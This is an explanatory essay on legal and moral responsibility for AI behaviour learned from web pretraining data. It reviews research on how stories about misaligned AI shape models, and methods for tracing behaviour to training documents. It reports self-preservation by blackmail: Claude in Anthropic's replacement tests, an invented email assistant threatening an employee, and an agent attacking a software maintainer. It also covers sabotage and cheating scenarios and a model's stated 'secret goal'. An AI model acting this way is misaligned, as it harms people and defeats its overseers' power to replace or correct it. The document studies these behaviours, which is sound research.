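# Who is answerable for behaviour that AI models learn from web-scale pretraining data

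## How web text becomes a model's behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models, as are the "agents" that companies now let send email and write software. A model's abilities and habits come from training rather than from rules its developer (the organisation that builds it) wrote for every situation. The longest stage of training uses trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Along with encyclopedia articles and cooking advice, the web contains threats, frauds and many stories in which machines turn on their owners. Models sometimes behave in ways that seem to come from such material, although nobody asked for it. When that behaviour hurts someone, it is not obvious who should answer for it: the developer, the people who wrote or collected the text, the company that deployed the model, or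 nobody.

### Learning by prediction

A model learns from the corpus by guessing what comes next. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with the sentence "The cat sat on a mat." A training program feeds the model the first five words and compares the model's guess for the sixth with the actual word. It then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that turn an input into an output, to make the next guess slightly better. The weights start more or less random. After trillions of guesses, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

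To predict text well, a model has to learn more than grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a model can only continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly if it has picked up the method of multiplication. To continue a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he wants himself, it needs some representation of what the man wants. On their account, a model comes out of pretraining able to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people, and both real and imagined AI systems. Later training refines one character, "the Assistant", which is the one users meet. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, are unsure how complete this account is. But it explains why web text might affect a model's conduct as well as its knowledge, since the web is full of examples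 of how people act and how they expect machines to act.

### From a web page to a trained model

Suppose a hobbyist posts a short story about a ship's computer that blackmails its captain. The page's route into a model usually begins with Common Crawl, a non-profit whose software visits websites and archives copies for anyone to use. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that a single two-week crawl contained 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts.

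Many developers do not disclose what they do with such archives. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its process in detail. The team began with 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, two-thirds of which were exact copies. After removing these, along with near-copies and repeated passages, the team had 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original number.

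Software then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and gave each one a quality score. The team trained the scoring program with chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones, so a page scored well if it resembled the good examples.

The team still had to decide how much of each topic to include. It trained many very small models on different blends, tested them, and calculated which proportions, or mixture weights, would give the best average result. That blend greatly raised the share of science and software. The team could also upsample, or repeat, the better-scoring pages within a topic. In one illustration, it discards the bottom 40 per cent of documents and repeats the top 5 per cent seven times. The story about the ship's computer might therefore appear in training seven times, once or never, depending on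 a score unrelated to blackmail.

The finished mixture contained 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1 per cent of them from Common Crawl. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.04 per cent. People made deliberate choices at every step, so the corpus was not simply "the internet". The tests that guided the blend measured skills such as mathematics, coding and question answering. The same choices also determined how much fiction about menacing computers went into the training data, but it seems nobody checked that.

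Developers differ in how much they select their training data themselves. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a small model whose makers took ready-made datasets, relied on the filters that the datasets' builders had applied, and set each source's share by its size on disk. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, whose data pipeline includes a program that looks for text the developer's policies prohibit.

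Training on the full mixture is called pretraining, and it takes up most of the effort. Work on the base model, which is the model before anyone turns it into an assistant, used over 90 per cent of Olmo 3's computing. Pretraining is followed by midtraining, which is the same guessing exercise on a smaller and more select body of text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. More than half of them were synthetic, meaning that software wrote them, mostly to teach mathematics, coding and reasoning.

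Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The model imitates example conversations, trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to success. Developers teach manners and safety mostly at this stage. However, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that tendencies acquired from text about AI weakened in post-training but did not disappear.

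### Who can see and change what

Many parties contribute to a finished product. Some firms fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further for their own purposes. Deployers use a model in a product or in their own work. One company may have several of these roles.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of web text | Their own pages | Whether well-behaved crawlers may copy those pages in future |
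| Crawl operators | The pages they collect | Which sites the crawler visits and what the archive offers |
| Dataset builders | The text, and what their filters remove | Filters, quality scores, deduplication |
| Developer | The corpus, the training process and the model | The corpus, the mixture and all later training |
| Firms that fine-tune | The model's outputs, and its weights if the developer has released them | The model's habits, through further training |
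| Deployers | Their own instructions and the model's work for them | Instructions, access to email and other tools, human checks, whether to use the model at all |
| Users | The replies they get | Their own requests |

Authors have the least control over a model's behaviour. A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to list pages that crawlers should not visit, and Common Crawl states that its crawler obeys these files. The organisation also runs an opt-out registry and, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), is helping to develop a common standard for stating such preferences. These measures don't change models that are already trained. An author who lets machines read a story has also hardly agreed to answer for what the machines do afterwards.

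The developer has by far the widest view of the training data, but even that view is limited. Olmo 3's mixture drew on 3.15 billion web documents. No staff could read that many, so a developer knows its corpus mainly through samples and the programs that sort it.

The way a developer releases a model affects how much control the developer keeps over it. In a closed release, customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, and the developer keeps the weights. As Ramakrishnan explains, the developer can then watch for problems, correct the model and cut off access. In an open release, anyone can download and alter the weights, and the developer can no longer correct the copies. A developer may also release the weights without disclosing the pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues note that leading experiments in reinforcement learning start from models released this way.

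*The Foundry Problem*, a Stanford Law School blog post, bases its argument about liability on this imbalance. It separates "structural defects", which arise in pretraining, from "instructional defects", which come from fine-tuning, prompts or deployment decisions. It argues that a fine-tuner can adjust behaviour only at the margins and cannot rebuild what pretraining made, so liability for structural defects belongs with the provider of the base model. The claim that nobody downstream can cure such defects is probably too strong, because later training does weaken inherited tendencies. A better argument is that a firm can only train against a tendency it has noticed, and most firms have never seen the text it came from.

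### Specified, rewarded or inherited

Some unwanted behaviour occurs because someone told the model to do it. If a debt-collection firm instructs its chatbot to frighten people who owe money, anyone who reads the instruction can easily trace the threats to the firm.

Other behaviour arises because post-training accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in its models' answers rose by 175 per cent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which a reward signal favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward and filtered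 creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Nobody intended the habit, but it came from a particular faulty component that its owner could find and remove.

It is harder to hold anyone responsible for inherited behaviour, because it comes from the corpus and no instruction or reward called for it. For example, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that wants only to make paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The test is decent evidence that the paperclips came from the pretraining data, but it is no evidence that Claude has a secret goal, since the researchers'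 own words supplied one.

These origins can overlap. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for serious misconduct by Claude models in Anthropic's tests: that training meant to instil good behaviour had accidentally encouraged the misconduct, that other training had generalised badly, or that safety training had left gaps in which the model reverted to its "pretraining prior", the behaviour that the corpus had made likely. They now think the last is largely responsible. On this explanation, the corpus supplied the tendency and the developer's later training failed to cover the situation in which it appeared. A developer can therefore contribute to an "inherited" behaviour by omission.

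### A threatening email

In an invented case, a freight company uses an AI assistant, built on another firm's model, to manage its office email. Messages in the inbox show that an employee is arranging for the company to replace the assistant on Friday. The assistant emails her, threatening to circulate her private correspondence unless she cancels the replacement. She develops a psychiatric illness and stops working. The developer never trained the model to threaten anyone, and the freight company never told it to. Specialists who examine the model think the tendency came from web text but are not certain. Apart from the employee's illness, the facts resemble staged tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail.

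Someone is answerable for harm if others can reasonably demand that they explain it, justify their part in it, or make it good. They are to blame only if they did something wrong and deserve reproach, and they are legally liable if a court would order them to pay or to put things right. A person can be answerable without being to blame or liable. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies in a properly conducted operation owes the family an account of what happened, though she is not to blame and no court would make her pay. Similarly, the employee could reasonably ask the developer what it knew about its corpus and how it had tested the model, before anyone has shown that the developer was careless and even if it turns out to have a good answer.

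If she wanted compensation, she would turn to tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them. She would have three main ways to bring a claim.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks to others. Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

Under strict liability, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. It applies only in certain areas, such as abnormally dangerous activities, and some scholars would add advanced AI.

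Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers of a defective product liable for the injuries it causes, sometimes without proof of carelessness. No American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

The kind of injury also matters. American negligence law recognises a duty to avoid causing purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so the employee's claim could fail before a court considered what was in the corpus.

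## Does the make-up of the corpus change how a model behaves?

To blame web text for the threatening email, the employee in the freight-company case would first have to show that web text can have such an effect. Lawyers call this general causation, which is whether something can cause a certain kind of harm, and distinguish it from specific causation, which is whether it caused the harm in a particular case. Epidemiologists showed that smoking can cause lung cancer by comparing large groups of people, but this did not settle why any particular smoker fell ill. Language-model researchers can run a cleaner comparison by training several models that differ only in part of their training text and seeing whether they behave differently.

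Tice and colleagues set out to test "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term they take from a March 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. A model is aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues other ends, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The suggestion is that text about misaligned AI makes models less aligned. If the corpus mostly portrays AI systems as liars and schemers, lying and scheming become likely continuations for a model told that it is an AI assistant.

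### The same model, four corpora

Tice and colleagues compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each version on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They left one corpus unchanged, removed most of the text about AI from another, and added synthetic documents to the other two. These documents, about 1 per cent of the total, described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one corpus and well in the other.

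The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents, which took forms such as news reports, research papers and film plots, covered only the first group, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per scenario. The textbook scenarios therefore tested whether an effect extended to situations the documents had not described.

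The team also tried adding the documents late, either only during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training after it. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column is for post-trained models given the instruction "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

| Corpus | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
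| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Bad examples added after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Good examples added after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 9 |

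Among the base models, adding good examples had a much larger effect than either removing text about AI or adding bad examples throughout. The ordinary corpus raised the misaligned rate on the article scenarios by 14 percentage points compared with the filtered corpus, and by 36 points compared with the corpus that had good examples throughout. How much harm the ordinary corpus did therefore depends on the baseline. Critics who use the enriched corpus as the baseline hold the developer to a more demanding standard, because they fault it for what it failed to add rather than for what it left in.

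The model trained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice 45 per cent of the time, but a model that chose at random would do so 50 per cent of the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because the team presented every scenario in both orders. The ordinary model's answers depended on the order of the options more than the other models' answers did, so part of its gap from the filtered model may reflect a poor grasp of the test rather than a tendency to misbehave. Guessing cannot explain the results of the models that received bad examples late, which made the misaligned choice about 60 to 74 per cent of the time.

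The filter was also crude. It removed any page that contained a listed term such as Skynet or OpenAI, or both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills". The pages it removed included a report of a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript that was partly an advertisement for a networking course. The experiment therefore compares a corpus with a normal amount of text about AI to one with very little, and cannot isolate the effect of sinister text. The team could afford only one training run per corpus, at roughly $35,000 each, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary by chance.

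Ordinary fiction may matter less than the main results suggest. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues used stories as the examples of good AI behaviour, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. The stories had far less effect than documents written around the test scenarios. The team suspects that this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery, or because small models cannot apply what they learn from a gentle story to a crisis. They did not test menacing fiction separately, but the result is a reason for caution about blaming fiction writers for how models behave.

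### What post-training leaves behind

The freight company's assistant had been post-trained, so the employee needs to know how much of a corpus effect survives post-training. Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models on the same 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, and with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" instruction, the model trained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given good examples throughout. The good examples lowered average scores on seven standard tests by only 2 to 4 percentage points, although scores on some individual tests fell further.

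One result does not fit the theory well. The model that received bad examples throughout ended up at 21 per cent, better than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that post-training may target bad behaviour more easily when a model has seen a lot of it. But models given the same kind of documents only near the end were still worse than the ordinary one after post-training. The researchers have no clear explanation for these patterns. These results make it unsafe to assume that bad text always makes a product behave worse, or that a developer who removed it would have sold a safer one.

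One of the comparison models, Olmo 2, made the misaligned choice in only 8 per cent of the article scenarios under the same instruction, even though it received none of the added documents. Olmo 2 is an earlier open model from the makers of Olmo 3 and has about as many weights as the experimental models. It differs from them in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause of its low score, but developers can evidently get a low score on this test in more than one way.

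### A test on a stronger model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and his colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a more capable model. It was similar to o4-mini, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The team left out safety training so that it would not mask or amplify the effect of the documents.

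On the original two-choice scenarios, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models scored much better. The gap also shrank on the textbook scenarios.

The models did not rank in the same order on more realistic tests. The team ran seven sets of chat tests, covering matters such as deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT use. On five of them, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same. The model trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of difficult choices affecting people's well-being, while the model trained on good examples did better on a test in which it faced replacement and had an opportunity to blackmail someone. When the models acted as agents, in tests such as coding tasks they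 could pass only by cheating, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable.

The blackmail result bears directly on the freight company's assistant, but it does not help the employee much. It suggests that the content of documents about AI can affect even a fairly strong model's tendency to blackmail. But the model behaved better on this test with either kind of document than with none, so stories of AI misconduct did not make it more likely to blackmail. OpenAI tentatively suggests that any text about alignment makes the subject more prominent in the model, which then learns good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning.

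### Why the results differ

The findings of the two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Where they used the same test, they found effects in the same direction. Tice and colleagues had no results for agentic tasks because their models were too weak to do them. Their scenarios also closely resembled the documents, and a model that has absorbed descriptions of what AIs do can easily show it on a two-choice question about what an AI would do. Nobody has shown that the large effects they measured carry over to a model running an office inbox.

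Timing may also matter. OpenAI added its documents between pretraining and post-training, and acknowledged that earlier changes might last better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. Each comment assessed the text above it against a written set of values. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end. Given unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the model with early comments chose the risky option less often than models trained without any, but the model with late comments did not.

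The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in the larger one. This suggests that such effects need not fade as models grow, although even the larger model is small by commercial standards. The benefit shrank when Minder and colleagues used ordinary conversations for post-training instead of conversations written in the same voice as the comments.

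This seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which late documents worked very well. Both findings could be true if late documents mainly teach a model how to act in the situations they describe, while broader habits take longer to form. That is only a guess, and it has at least one exception. In the same study, late comments were enough to make models better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

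Reinforcement learning is another likely reason, because it was the main part of OpenAI's post-training and the first experiment left it out. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an imaginary world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on examples in which both principles gave the same answer, so the examples did not favour either one. When the principles later conflicted, a model that had seen the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

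The effect was fragile. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens of midtraining text. In a separate test on a smaller model, the team used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. Without written reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by only 8 per cent over a control model, compared with 34 per cent with worked examples. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

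These results make OpenAI's finding less surprising. They also suggest that the corpus matters most where later training doesn't address a behaviour or addresses it ambiguously, and that a little contrary evidence can override the corpus's influence. Commercial post-training is long and varied, so it probably contains a lot of such evidence, some of it accidental.

Size alone does not explain the disagreement. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports work by a group that included Korbak and several members of Tice's team. They invented a new token and trained a base model on documents saying that AI systems misbehave only in a special mode marked by that token. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice with the token present and tested it without the token. In a model with 120 billion weights,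 the documents cut the rate of dangerous advice from 49 to 21 per cent and wider misconduct from 41 to 17 per cent.

Text added before post-training can affect what a large model learns from post-training. But the method did not work reliably on related models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, which suggests that success depends more on details of the training recipe than on size. O'Brien and colleagues also found that prompts resembling those used in the fine-tuning could bring the misconduct back without the token. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice was simpler and worked at least as well overall.

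### Does later training simply matter more?

Some people doubt that any of this is important. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. Critics told the group that publishing such stories might help bring them about. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, was written before either of the main experiments and argues that pretraining is a "minority influence" on a model's alignment.

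The group notes that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most people who write on the web do not. When Claude does misbehave, for example by flattering users, the group thinks the usual cause is something post-training rewarded. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats at its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The group expected reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to grow from between 1 and 10 per cent of the computing used to train a model to about half in 2026. It admits that it has no formal argument linking a stage's share of computing to its share of influence over a model's values.

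Much of this objection has held up well. OpenAI's experiment and the one with trading crews both found that later training can outweigh what a model learns from documents about AI. But an influence can be small on average and still determine how a model behaves in an unusual situation, as Kutasov and colleagues think it did in Anthropic's tests of Claude. The objection would therefore defeat a claim that web text determines a model's character, but it is much weaker against a claim that web text explains a rare lapse in circumstances that post-training never covered.

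The group also argues that any single essay or story is "a drop in the ocean" of training text, so its author has almost no effect on the result. The group doubts the effect, but if experiments did show a serious problem, it would look to AI companies to fix it by cleaning or labelling their data, since nobody could organise the whole world to stop writing about dangerous AI.

Other researchers have argued that pretraining is more powerful than it looks, because models tend to return to it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this "elasticity". They treat a model as a way of compressing text, since a passage that a model predicts well takes less space to store. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and that the large one is *k* times the size of the small one. Someone then trains the model a little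 on a third dataset, whose size relative to the alignment dataset is *l*. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment datasets. Their theorem states that

dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*).

The symbol Θ means "in proportion to, within constant limits". The extra training damages what the model learned from the alignment data roughly *k* times as fast as what it learned in pretraining. Because pretraining corpora are vastly larger than alignment datasets, a small amount of extra training could undo much of a developer's safety work. The proof simplifies how training works and relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which the researchers consider its main theoretical weakness.

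Their experiments used models with up to 13 billion weights. In one, they saved copies of a model at different points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one was easier in every comparison. In another experiment, they trained models on up to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training lost their safe behaviour fastest, and then levelled off. Larger models, and models with more pretraining, also lost it faster at first.

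This is good evidence that safety training can be shallow. It is weaker evidence that models return to their pretraining, because the unsafe answers themselves pushed the models in that direction. A fairer test is to continue training on material unrelated to safety and see whether the earlier behaviour returns. Tice and colleagues reported in a first draft in December 2025 that it did, after further training on multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test with far more data, and they said in a footnote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". They report in the final version that models roughly kept their post-training behaviour through 728 million tokens of this material.

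A model's corpus may affect it in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with about 1 billion weights and finished pretraining each on a different 500 million tokens, such as general web pages, mathematics or text about handling harmful requests. After identical fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. The team then trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the copy that had finished on web pages and by 24 in the copy that had finished on text about handling harmful requests.

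The protection appeared only when the safety text came last. It almost vanished when the team added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already trained on 4 trillion, so it may be negligible in a commercial model unless the developer uses much more such text. Even so, the experiment shows that two models can pass the same checks but respond differently to the next round of training because of what was in their corpora. Similarly, in the trading experiment, the model that had stopped following the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as the model that obeyed it.

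### From models in general to one assistant

An expert witness for the freight company's employee could use these experiments to rebut the claim that web text has no effect on a model's conduct. Connecting the text to her email would be much harder. In nearly all of the experiments, researchers added concentrated doses of text chosen or written for the purpose and knew exactly how the models' training differed. The assistant's developer did not plant stories about blackmail in its corpus. The closest match is the comparison between ordinary web text and a corpus with most mentions of AI removed, but that involved small models answering two-choice questions. To repeat it for the assistant, someone would have to train a second copy without the suspect text, put it through the same post-training and give it the same inbox. Even then, a difference in how often the two copies made threats would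 give only a probability that the text caused this particular threat.

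## Tracing a particular behaviour back to the corpus

Experiments can show that web text can make a model behave worse, but the freight company's employee has to show specific causation, meaning that web text made this assistant write this email. Someone investigating a model has advantages over a doctor looking for the cause of a patient's illness. The investigator can put the model in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail at a time. If she works for the developer, she can also look up what the model was trained on and, at great expense, train it again on something else. Anthropic has published the fullest account of such an investigation.

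### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested how models working as office assistants behaved when they faced replacement. In one version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then read emails showing that a man named Kyle was having an affair and was about to wipe it. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* states that the people in these simulations were fictional and that nobody came to harm.

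In a follow-up, Anthropic (2026) describes a similar case that has since occurred outside the laboratory. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

Based on several findings, Kutasov and his co-authors attributed Claude's blackmail to a gap in its safety training, where the model fell back on its pretraining prior. They favoured this explanation over accidental rewards for blackmail or bad generalisation from other tasks.

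Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the blackmail tests the model was operating an email account. When the team ran a reduced version of this training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. If the rewards had encouraged misconduct, it should have risen. The result is weaker evidence about bad generalisation from other tasks, because the reduced version concentrated on alignment data and left out most of the tasks a commercial model is trained on.

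Kutasov and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, calling the AI Claude in some runs and a randomly chosen name in others. They found much more misconduct under the other names, although the rate was still quite high under "Claude". They suggest that safety training had attached good conduct to a character called Claude, and that under another name the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. The test is good evidence that safety training had not changed the model's idea of AIs in general, but it cannot show where that idea came from.

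The team then tried to change the idea itself by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Afterwards, they trained both this model and a copy that had not been trained on the stories on ordinary conversations. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a larger experiment, the team combined documents about the constitution with positive stories, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In further runs, models that started reinforcement learning with this advantage kept it.

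### Why a remedy does not prove the origin

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. The stories' success in improving the model's behaviour gives this only weak support, because good stories could improve a model's behaviour even if bad ones had never made it worse.

The success of training on good fiction does not show that a shortage of it caused the blackmail, because the team's other remedies also worked. The researchers trained Claude on answers to scenarios much like the tests, after revising the answers to explain the values behind each decision. The average rate of misconduct across three tests fell from 22 to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety exercises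 also helped.

The stories may also have taught the model something new instead of correcting what it had already learned. Many stories narrated a character's reasoning, or showed the character handling self-criticism and difficult conversations calmly. The researchers say they are uncertain which features mattered.

A direct test would be to remove the sinister fiction from the corpus, retrain the model and see whether it blackmailed people less often. Kutasov and colleagues report no such test. Their case for a gap in the safety training is fairly strong, and whatever a model does in such a gap must come largely from earlier training. The more specific attribution to science fiction about AI is mostly a plausible guess. The model could have learned what people do with compromising emails from thrillers, court reports and news stories about human blackmailers, and its instructions gave it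 a motive. In one example, the model's reasoning was that it had to blackmail Kyle because a wiped model could no longer serve American interests.

### Scoring documents by their influence

Other researchers start from the model's output and try to work back to particular documents. They call this training-data attribution. The ideal method would be to delete one document, train the model again and compare the two models, but nobody can do that billions of times. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

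I(*z*, *z′*) = ∇L(θ\*, *z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, *z*).

Here *z* is a training document, such as a story about a blackmailing computer, and *z′* is the text under investigation, such as the threatening email. θ\* is the trained model's weights, and L is its loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. The gradient ∇L is a list with one entry for each weight, showing how the loss on a text would change if that weight moved slightly. H, the Hessian, is a table showing how each entry in the gradient changes as the weights move, averaged over the training data. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a document's gradient into how far training on that document would shift the weights. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added to give a single score. A high positive score means that training on the story made the model more likely to produce the email.

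For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes training stopped at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss. Developers rarely train for that long, and the usual mathematical corrections change what the score measures. Even exact retraining would be unreliable, because random differences between training runs can change which documents seem to matter.

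An investigator can trace more than a single email. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines attribution for any behaviour expressible as a number that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the total loss on a collection of threats. Such a total suits a claim about a tendency better than a claim about one sentence, but it does not make the approximations any more accurate.

Sindlinger and her co-authors tested whether the scores pick out the right text. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained the pattern or supported the fact. For the questions that only the first model got right, they checked whether the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those they had removed.

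The best method succeeded up to 86 per cent of the time for one grammatical pattern, but only 30 per cent for another, which a simple keyword search found every time. For facts, no method did better than 35 per cent. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, for example Paris but not France. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These sentences may have influenced the model, since it can learn to guess Paris from seeing the name often, but a court would not expect to see them as the source of a statement.

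Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame". They also deliberately chose properties that plausibly depend on specific sentences. A readiness to threaten people probably depends on much more varied text, so their figures may well be too optimistic for the employee's case. Web corpora also contain many near-copies and many pages that resemble the relevant ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that both reduce accuracy, and that keyword search beats influence scores on some tests and loses on others.

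The newest figures on the accuracy and computing demands of attribution methods come from *dattri-LLM*, a software library (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers briefly trained three models further on 512 short passages. They then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and compared the real effect of each omission with the effect the methods had estimated. A score of 1 would mean that the estimates ranked the effects perfectly. The best score was 0.845 on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, but only 0.633 on an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion. The method that did best on GPT-2 needed too much memory to run on the larger models. Finding an influential passage among billions is also far harder than finding one among 512.

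The computation required is becoming less of an obstacle. On a model with 110 billion weights, the library scored about six passages of 512 tokens a second, using four high-end processors. At that speed, they would need about 62 years to score a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. A developer with 10,000 such processors could in principle finish in nine days. The employee could not do it, because she has neither the weights nor the corpus.

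### Matching words

Searching the corpus for the model's own words takes less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open models. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones and displays documents that contain them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds per reply. The search is fast because the team sorted the corpus in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words, so the software can go straight to a phrase.

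The same researchers caution that a match does not mean the document caused the reply. A common phrase may appear on thousands of pages, and the model could have produced it without any one of them. A document can also influence a reply without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with some variables renamed. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival tool on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

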